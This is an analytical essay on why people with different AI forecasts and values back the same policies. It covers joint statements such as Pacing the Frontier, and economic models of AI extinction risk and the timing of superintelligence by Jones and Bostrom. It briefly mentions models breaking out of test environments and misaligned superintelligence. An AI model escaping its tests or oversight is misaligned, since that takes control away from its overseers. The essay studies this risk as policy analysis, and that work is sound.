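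The two groups disagree about more than dates. If strong AGI came gradually, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain useful, though they consider that outcome too far off to plan for. The *AI 2027* authors think AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI. Both groups could still support a measure that takes effect only when strong AGI seems close, but they would have much more trouble agreeing on one that is worth taking only if strong AGI is coming soon.

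### Shared policies, separate reasons

The Asterisk authors agree that developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test models during and after training. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. They also want governments to employ people who can evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake. They argue mainly that these policies make sense in any plausible future. That explains why both groups can support the policies, but it doesn't show which belief either group relied on.

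They do give separate reasons for opposing secrecy in AI research. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic plan to automate their own research, and *AI 2027* argues that this could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better and better successors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data to prevent one. Both sides nevertheless want companies to publish news of capabilities and safety incidents quickly. *AI 2027* warns that secrecy would hide the most dangerous event in its forecast, while Narayanan and Kapoor want oversight to work however transformative AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself, so disclosure would help them find out whether it is.

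Both groups also recommend against giving today's AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that handing over important decisions may make sense once someone has rigorously shown that an AI is aligned or under adequate control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain one of the main jobs left for people. The *AI 2027* team may therefore see the rule as temporary, while Narayanan and Kapoor may see it as close to permanent.

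### A prohibition with many reasons behind it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reproduces the one-sentence text. It calls for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would not be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the project.

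The signers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Mike Mullen, once America's most senior military officer, also signed, as did Prince Harry and an AI adviser to the Pope. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatures and placed the statement in a series of open letters that includes one from 2023 on the risk of extinction.

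A short preamble, quoted in Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security and human extinction, so signers could pick the one that worried them. In the comments Hardin collected, Bengio mentions misalignment and malicious use, and wants the public to have more say. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes companies a fortune from advertising. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls smarter-than-human machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary.

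These reasons would lead to different recommendations if the two conditions were ever met. Russell describes the statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", so he would presumably accept superintelligence once those measures existed. Moore might still oppose it on moral grounds. Both can sign because the statement calls for a prohibition at least until both conditions are met, without committing signatories to ending it then.

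The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed more about public opinion than his evidence supports. An accompanying poll found that only 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, and Tegmark said that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". But a person can want regulation and also want America to win a race, as many supporters of chip controls do. A better figure for his purpose is the 64 per cent who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

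### A request from inside the AI companies

Pacing the Frontier, published on 28 July 2026, is an open letter from employees of AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask anyone to use those tools yet.

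The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Seventy people on the copied list had left public comments, and some of them would clearly disagree about when to slow down. The last column of the table is inferred from what each person wrote.

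| Signer | Stated belief | Likely view on slowing down soon |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Gao, OpenAI | The race is deadly, and survival depends on coordinating to slow it | In favour |
| Micah Carroll, OpenAI | The world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban | Open to it, and to stronger measures |
| Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic | The current pace isn't yet dangerous, but automated research could make it so | Not yet |
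| Danny Sawyer, Google | Pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good | Reluctant, but would want any attempt to follow a plan |
| Dylan Moore, OpenAI | The United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance | Only if competitors are bound too |
| Luke Drago, Thinking Machines | Many proposals for a slowdown put control of AI in a few hands | Only if no single actor gains control |

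An anonymous signer from Meta thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' hacking abilities, but worried that weaker models could attack hospitals and schools with poor security around the clock.

Decision theory explains why all these people could sign. Let r be the chance that the world will need to slow AI, V the value of having the tools ready if it does, and K the cost of developing them. Developing them is worthwhile when r × V is greater than K. If V is 100 and K is 1, anyone who thinks r is above 1 per cent should sign. Suppose slowing down immediately would lose 40 in value, and would gain 100 if it turned out to be necessary. Only people who put r above 40 per cent should recommend that. Gao and Hadfield could disagree about whether r is above 40 per cent while both putting it well above 1 per cent.

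Drago's concern about concentrated power would raise K. If he saw a 10 per cent chance that someone would misuse the tools and do damage worth 50, he would add 5 to K and should then sign only if he thought r was above 6 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why support for a request with a small downside and a large possible benefit is weak evidence of what its supporters believe, since signing rules out only the lowest estimates of r.

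### Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements

Sunstein (1995) described this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He argued that participants in legal disputes often agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When an abstract question divides them, they move to a more particular one. For instance, two judges might agree that a city can't ban a certain march, although one values free speech because it helps voters choose well and the other because people have a right to express themselves. Sunstein considers such agreements a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree to show one another respect. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1996), he suggested that they matter just as much in democratic discussion outside the courts.

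Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). Some researchers study AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, while others worry about much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups set aside their theoretical dispute when it seems unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem needs urgent attention.

In their examples, people support the same policy for different reasons. One researcher might want AI laboratories to think harder before publishing risky work because criminals could exploit it, and another because it might one day help someone build dangerous advanced AI. Rules against opaque systems that steer people's behaviour could appeal both to critics of commercial surveillance and to someone who fears that one generation will use AI to impose its values on all later ones.

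Stix and Maas also think that experts have more influence on policy when they act together. They cite the scientists who opposed missile defence systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed closely on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their contrasting case is nanotechnology, where researchers may have lost a chance to promote responsible development because of a public quarrel in 2003. A few historical cases can't show how much unity mattered, since the missile treaty also depended on what the American and Soviet governments wanted.

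### Finding common ground for other people

In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (2024), Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, of the Georgetown centre that later hosted the workshop, made a similar case about two feuding camps in Washington. They call the camps "doomers", who fear catastrophe from future AI, and "ethicists", who want action on current harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. Arnold and Toner warned that industry lobbyists benefit while the two camps attack each other.

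Arnold and Toner recommend six kinds of policy that each camp could support for its own reasons:

- more AI expertise in government;
- better science for measuring what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are;
- independent audits, which the government could encourage by requiring them for some of the AI it buys;
- a public system for tracking incidents, with powers to investigate;
- disclosure of training data, test results and risk management;
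- clear legal liability for harm.

An incident register, for example, would give ethicists a record of present harms to act on. Doomers could use the same record to look for ways more powerful systems might fail, if future systems resemble current ones.

The Asterisk essay also recommends government expertise, audits and disclosure, although its authors disagree about a different question. Support for these three policies is therefore especially weak evidence of anyone's forecast. If an author wants independent audits, readers can infer that the author doesn't trust companies to assess themselves, but not whether the author is worried about biased hiring software, superintelligence or both.

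In a 2026 RAND paper, Predd and colleagues look for common ground at a more general level. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way to coexist with it in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability between competing powers to make that possible. Nearly everyone in AI strategy could accept both aims. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would provide stability, while MIRI thinks stability requires a halt that all countries can verify. The shared aims don't help anyone choose between those plans, but they give the two sides a common question to work on.

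Predd and colleagues, like Arnold and Toner, describe what opposing camps could agree on. These proposals are weaker evidence than a joint statement because nobody from the camps had to sign them.

### Selection for agreement

A joint statement contains only what its signers could all accept, so it can't show how much they agree overall. The Asterisk piece lists eleven points of agreement and gives much less space to the policies that would divide its authors, such as a halt to AI development or limits on open weights. Signers are also a selected group. Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that about 4 per cent of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed Pacing the Frontier by the evening of 28 July. Trask's estimates by company range from 9.8 per cent at Anthropic to 1.9 per cent at Google. The rest may have disagreed, missed the letter or preferred to stay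 out of it.

Despite this objection, joint statements can show that people with opposed beliefs sometimes recommend the same measure. That is their main use here, and it requires only some clear cases. Gao and Hadfield provide one, however many of their colleagues declined to sign. The objection does apply to estimates of how common such agreement is, which a reader would need to calculate a likelihood ratio.

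The Asterisk essay is also less selective than it looks, because it grew out of a search for disagreement. People who spend two days looking for a dispute are less likely to miss one than people who meet to write a consensus statement.

Signers' motives are harder to account for. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Pacing the Frontier, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee could therefore have signed partly because it was safe. Others signed to show their support. In the comments that akrolsmir copied, David Clyde of OpenAI doubts that the world can negotiate a slowdown fast enough but thinks it valuable to demonstrate broad agreement, so his signature doesn't show that he expects the recommended effort to succeed.

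### Vague wording

People can also sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Russell wrote that the Statement on Superintelligence is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". If both are sincere, they endorsed somewhat different recommendations.

Pacing the Frontier split its readers in a similar way. CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down so that safety could catch up. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Among the signers, Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what "pace" meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down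 means directing more of the industry's abilities towards safety, not doing less research and development.

Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter clause by clause. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that "address emerging risks" could refer to models breaking out of test environments today or to future machines that replace humanity. He thinks the public will take the phrase in its milder sense, while many signers intend the graver one. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research gets out of control.

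Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is ambiguous, but he says this was deliberate and defends it. He thinks the letter would have lost many signatures if it had said "stop", and that the milder version lets people support preparation without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares was glad the letter existed. He had also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, although he would have worded that one differently too.

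Whether vagueness matters depends on which part of an agreement is vague. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreements on particular practices. Abstract phrases help people with different values adopt a constitution together, but someone has to decide later what the phrases require. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement on something like "responsible AI development" could discourage debate about principles and still not get any policy adopted. They recommend tying agreements to concrete actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

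By that standard, Pacing the Frontier makes a partly concrete request. It names an actor, the American government, and a task, developing tools, but it is vague about the reasons for the task and what the tools would do. The vague reasons do little harm, because people can support the same research programme for different reasons. Vagueness about the tools is more serious, since Drago and Gao might want to build quite different ones.

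### When the agreement ends

An agreement that leaves out people's reasons also leaves out the circumstances in which they would abandon it. Stix and Maas acknowledge that this can make such agreements brittle, and that nobody may know in advance which new question will break them. If American and Chinese officials had working tools for pacing AI and China then refused to take part, Dylan Moore would want America to keep going, while Gao might still want it to slow down. Amodei, who signed in July, was calling for a slower pace by September, but signing didn't commit Hadfield to do the same.

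Stix and Maas reply that these agreements are a stopgap for urgent problems, and that people should keep debating the underlying questions. They also warn that two groups that settle on policy X too early may end a conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y. The claim that a problem is too urgent to wait for that conversation is itself a belief about AI, and they admit that others might dispute it.

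But a policy can outlast the agreement that produced it. If the Asterisk authors persuaded a government to require independent audits, the auditors would keep working even after disagreement over superintelligence split the authors. Some developments could also bring the authors closer together, since Narayanan and Kapoor have said that self-improving AI would make them less confident in their own view. For the same reason, the Asterisk authors are trying to develop measurements that would show which of their two futures is coming while there is still time to prepare.

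## Economic models: the same risk estimate, opposed plans

Anna and Clara, two of the imaginary advisers introduced earlier, agreed about every probability and still gave opposite advice. Real authors never differ in their values alone, so nobody can tell from their plans how much of a dispute comes from values. An economic modeller can hold every belief fixed, change one value and see how that affects the recommendation.

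### How long to run a dangerous AI

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model of this kind in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by g = 10 per cent a year while it runs, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years. Each year of use also carries a chance δ (delta) of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive on the first day. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption for ever.

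Suppose people are considering one more year of use. The cost is a chance δ of losing their whole future, and the benefit is a future with 10 per cent more consumption. To compare the two, Jones writes v(c) for the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c a year, measured in years of that consumption. Another year is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, so society should stop when

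v(c) = g/δ.

For the United States he values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) starts at about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. If δ is 1 per cent, g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, γ (gamma). At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich they already are. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. By Jones's figures, the average American's wellbeing is 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. At γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5.

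With c measured in multiples of today's consumption, v(c) is 6 + log c when γ = 1, 7c − 1 when γ = 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ = 3. Setting each equal to 10 gives Jones's results for δ = 1 per cent.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Best length of use if δ = 1% | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction | Best length of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% | None |
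| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% | None |

At γ = 1, people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. By comparison, American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. People with the same beliefs but γ = 2 should stop after four and a half years.

If δ is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so all three should refuse to start. The threshold is a δ of about 1.67 per cent for everyone, because Jones sets today's v(c) at 6 whatever γ is. Advice never to use the AI therefore reveals something about an adviser's δ but nothing about their γ. Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and he thinks the reasonable range surely includes both. At γ = 1, moving from the lower value to the higher one changes the recommendation from 40 years of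 use to none.

The rule doesn't depend on the number of people or the discount rate, because both scale the harm and the benefit equally. Two people who agree on δ and γ should therefore run this AI for the same length of time, even if one cares about the distant future and the other heavily discounts it.

Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble, since extra consumption is worth more to them. By his equations, someone with γ = 2 and half the average American's consumption would want about five years of AI growth even at δ = 2 per cent, whereas the average American would want none.

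### Three advisers who recommend four and a half years

Jones varies γ and calculates the resulting recommendation. A reader of a plan has to infer the assumptions from the recommendation, and Jones's equations show how unreliable that inference can be. The following calculation uses his equations but isn't in his paper.

Running the AI for 4.5 years multiplies consumption by 1.57. A year of life is then worth about 6.45 years' consumption to someone with γ = 1, 10 to someone with γ = 2 and 15.6 to someone with γ = 3. Stopping at that point is right if g/δ equals the same number, so dividing 10 per cent by each figure gives the δ that would lead each adviser to recommend 4.5 years:

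- γ = 1 and δ of about 1.55 per cent, for a total risk of 7 per cent;
- γ = 2 and δ of 1 per cent, for a total risk of 4 per cent;
- γ = 3 and δ of about 0.64 per cent, for a total risk of 3 per cent.

All three advisers recommend the same thing, although the first thinks the AI is more than twice as dangerous as the third does. For any length of use above zero, every γ of 1 or more has a δ that leads to that recommendation. Probabilities and utilities offset each other here as they do in decision theory, though economists use this model for other purposes.

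A small change in the estimated risk could reverse the first adviser's recommendation but would barely affect the other two. If safety research cut each adviser's δ by a fifth, the first would want to run the AI for about 21 years, the second for 6.6 and the third for 5.6. If δ turned out to be a tenth higher than each had thought, the first would refuse to start, while the other two would still want to run it for about four years.

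### AI that lengthens lives

In a second version of the model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction on the day society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, which he calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time risk that people should accept in each case.

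| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Two people might both put the risk at 10 per cent and expect AI to bring 10 per cent growth but no increase in lifespan. If one has a γ close to 1 and the other has a γ of 2, only the first should adopt the AI. At a γ of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

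Longer lives have such a large effect because the ceiling on wellbeing doesn't limit their value. Jones describes a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction as "in the same units". His figures explain the 25 to 30 per cent. The model discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, half of which is the chance of dying. Halving the death rate reduces the discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which makes the future worth a third more. A one-in-four chance of losing that future exactly cancels the gain.

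Beliefs about medicine can therefore divide people as sharply as values can. Two people with γ = 2 who agree on a 10 per cent risk should give opposite advice if only one of them expects AI to halve the death rate.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk, so knowing that an author cares about the distant future isn't enough to predict whether they will recommend caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate for γ = 2 in the singularity case, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if death rates stay the same, because people have more to lose. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. He confirms the second result with a simpler example. If the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespan, the population eventually doubles, so someone who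 wants the greatest total wellbeing should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the AI safer. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view could justify lower limits.

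### Counting only years of life

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), counts years of life instead of consumption. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who exist now. On that view, he thinks building superintelligence is like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

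The average person alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing and everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If AI adds only 20 years of life, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the limit falls to 33 per cent. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, the limit goes back up to 67 per cent.

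Two people who value years of life in the same way and agree that x is 50 per cent should therefore recommend opposite things if one expects a cure for ageing and the other expects 20 more years of life. Two people who agree about medicine can also disagree about how much later years count. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, Bostrom's 40 expected years are worth about 18 and his 1,400 are worth about 33, which lowers the limit from 97 per cent to 44. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if two people agree on every fact in the model, including a 50 per cent risk that research can't reduce, the one who doesn't discount should launch at once and the one who discounts at 3 per cent should never launch.

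### When to launch

Bostrom's next version allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, so the choice is no longer just between launching now and never. Each year of waiting brings a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch, but research also lowers the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula in his appendix implies that people should wait to launch until the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. If research halves the risk each year, they should wait until it has fallen to about 3 per cent. If it removes only a hundredth a year, they should launch at any risk below 69 per cent, because waiting would reduce the risk too little.

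Very fast and very slow research therefore both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best delay is 1.7 years if research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, 9.4 years if it removes 10 per cent, and zero if it removes 1 per cent. Someone who recommends launching soon might be very optimistic about alignment research or have almost given up on it.

The table below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay when research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. Each row after the first adds an assumption to those in the row above.

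| Assumptions about value | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Mild risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

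Discounting lengthens the delay here because it reduces the value of the centuries that people hope to gain, while the risk of dying soon still counts almost fully. But if life after superintelligence is much better than life now, an impatient person wants it to begin sooner, so a higher discount rate can shorten the delay.

Bostrom applies risk aversion to years of life, while Jones applies it to consumption, so their γ values aren't comparable. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical value from health economics. Before discounting, this makes a life 35 times as long worth only about 14 times as much. The same value explains why someone might refuse a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. Twice as many years would be worth only about 1.7 times as much, so a 50% chance of getting them is worth less than the years the person already has.

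Different combinations of belief and value can produce the same date in this model too. Suppose two people both start from a 20 per cent risk. One doesn't discount and expects research to halve the risk each year. The other discounts at 3 per cent and expects research to remove only a tenth of it each year. Both should wait 2.6 years.

Bostrom then splits the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a possible pause between building it and fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system and use its abilities in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". An author who held this view could oppose a pause today and demand one later without changing their mind.

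### Priority to the worst off

These averages hide conflicts of interest. Old and sick people may die during a delay, and people with hard lives have less to lose, so on Bostrom's view these groups should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, healthy and comfortable people. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off, and giving the worst off this priority makes the best launch date earlier.

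The result depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom considers but rejects a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. This view would favour the young, who could lose their normal span in a failed launch, and would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks dying at a normal age appeals to people largely because of the illness and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their remaining time, but the patients weren't asked to risk anyone else's life for more of it.

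Two people who agree about the risk and both want to help the worst off can still disagree about the date, because one is thinking of old people and the other of children.

### The impersonal view

An impersonal view also counts the value of people who will exist only if humanity survives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) worked out what this implies for someone who wants to maximize total wellbeing. He estimated that, even on conservative assumptions, every second of delay in settling our galactic supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential human lives.

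Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction should take priority over haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while human choices might delay settlement by years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Ten million years is 1 per cent of a billion, so he estimated that lowering the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

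The two views give opposite advice in a simple case. Suppose the risk from superintelligence has fallen to 1 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year, so waiting another year would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. For existing people with today's death rates, that reduction isn't worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. On the impersonal view, the same reduction would justify a delay of about a million years.

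Even so, an impersonal view doesn't always favour waiting. If nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers carried a yearly extinction risk above 0.1 per cent, and superintelligence would remove that risk, waiting another year would make humanity's survival less likely. Concern for long-run survival can also support faster growth. According to Bostrom, before Aschenbrenner wrote *Situational Awareness*, he argued in a 2020 economics paper that growth might shorten the period in which humanity can destroy itself but can't yet afford to spend heavily on safety.

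The 2026 paper develops an argument Bostrom had already made in 2003, so the two papers don't show a change of mind. He wrote in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If nobody alive today could live long enough to enjoy the far future, he thought, existing people would lose about 40 years each to extinction, a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease. If they had even a small chance of living that long, speed would matter a great deal to them. The 2026 paper puts numbers on this second case.

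### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the paper for recommending an immediate launch in some cases with a 95 per cent risk of disaster. The simplest timing model does give this result when safety research makes no progress, but with a 3 per cent discount rate the result changes to never launching.

Häggström mainly complains that restricting the analysis to existing people works as a "deniability clause". Bostrom can publish a case for speed and, when challenged, say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. A note at the top of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives this complaint some force, because it says the impersonal analysis "might never get done". The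 note also warns that anyone choosing a timeline all things considered would have to weigh other important factors.

Häggström also objects that the model counts people's wellbeing but ignores most of their preferences. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a plausible guess, but he doesn't cite a survey. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. That omission weakens the comparison with surgery, since a surgeon who calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life would still have to ask the patient.

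Some commenters on the online version said that people want their children to flourish and the world to continue, and that a count of healthy years leaves out both. Others thought that the person-affecting assumption determines the answer before the calculation begins. Several asked why the paper gives so little attention to other ways of extending life, such as biotechnology or preserving people's brains for later revival.

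Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it might be part of a more plausible, more complex view, and that it helps to study the parts one at a time when ethics is complicated. He also argued that governments behave more like people who care about their living citizens than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever exist, so the impersonal assumptions of his earlier papers fit actual politics even less well. He answered the point about wanting to protect one's children by saying that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine or brain preservation would be a good reason to wait longer, and that people might well quote the paper out of context.

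His defence of studying one view at a time is reasonable, but the results may change when that view is combined with another. One commenter adjusted the model so that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that purely self-interested people should wait about eight months and launch at a risk of 19 per cent. People willing to make that sacrifice can wait nearly 11 years and launch at about 6 per cent. Most people probably care at least that much about what happens after they die, so this concern could delay the recommended launch by about a decade.

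Another commenter noticed that the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people, if the survivors live for 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would be horrified by the second bargain. Jones's model also treats the two kinds of risk alike.

The models also include no outcome worse than death. Some commenters feared permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, which would be worse, and that possibility should lower the acceptable risk. But Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so people might tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

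Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, because nobody can choose the date on which superintelligence arrives. A pause might come too early, move the work into secret military programmes, intensify competition between states or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced worldwide prohibition worries him more. So someone who thinks the ideal delay is ten years could still oppose MIRI's treaty because they distrust the means.

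### From imaginary advisers to real authors

We can't tell from these models alone why Amodei disagrees with Scher and colleagues over a halt. In Jones's second model, two people facing the same 10 per cent risk could split this way because one has γ = 1 and the other γ = 2, or because both have γ = 2 but expect different things from medicine. Amodei may also disagree with Scher and colleagues about the risk itself.

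Jones and Bostrom use models to prove that a difference in values would be enough to produce opposite recommendations, but neither tests whether real people disagree about AI for this reason. To show that such a difference caused a particular disagreement, a reader would need evidence about each author's risk estimate, the benefits they expect, whose interests they count and how they treat later years. Some people argue explicitly about these values. For example, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*. But a stated value may not be the one that decides an author's recommendation.

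Bostrom warns against expecting people's opinions to match the interests the model assigns them. An old person might oppose a fast launch because they love their grandchildren, think AI is more dangerous than their neighbours do, or doubt that life afterwards would be any better. Others might want superintelligence soon for profit or glory, or misjudge what is good for them. Guessing from age, health or income why a person favours speed considers only one of several possible explanations.

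## Published plans that share forecasts and recommend opposite courses

The closest real counterpart to Jones's and Bostrom's models is a pair of authors who expect the same progress in AI but give opposite advice. A reader can look for other beliefs they disagree about. If those beliefs alone could explain the opposite advice, the case doesn't show that values made the difference, though values may have contributed.

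### Situational Awareness and Plan A

Leopold Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* disagree about what America should do, but their forecasts are very close. Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by about 2027 and, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, vastly superhuman AI about a year later. The legal publication Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, which is better evidence that he believed it than *Situational Awareness* alone. In a July 2026 interview, Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the *AI 2027* group, gave a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research. Both men expect the balance of power to swing sharply towards whichever country builds superintelligence first.

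In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner advises America and its allies to reach superintelligence about two years ahead of China. They could then use part of that lead to work on safety. Once they were clearly going to win, they would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepted limits on dangerous technology.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the deal between the United States and China first. Its early list of priorities, *What you can do about AI 2027*, called for the two countries to coordinate, with inspectors and checks built into chips, and to slow down if safety required it. The same page recommended *Situational Awareness*, with a reservation. In the group's full plan, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander,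 who worked on the plan, describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* as a wish list, not a prediction.

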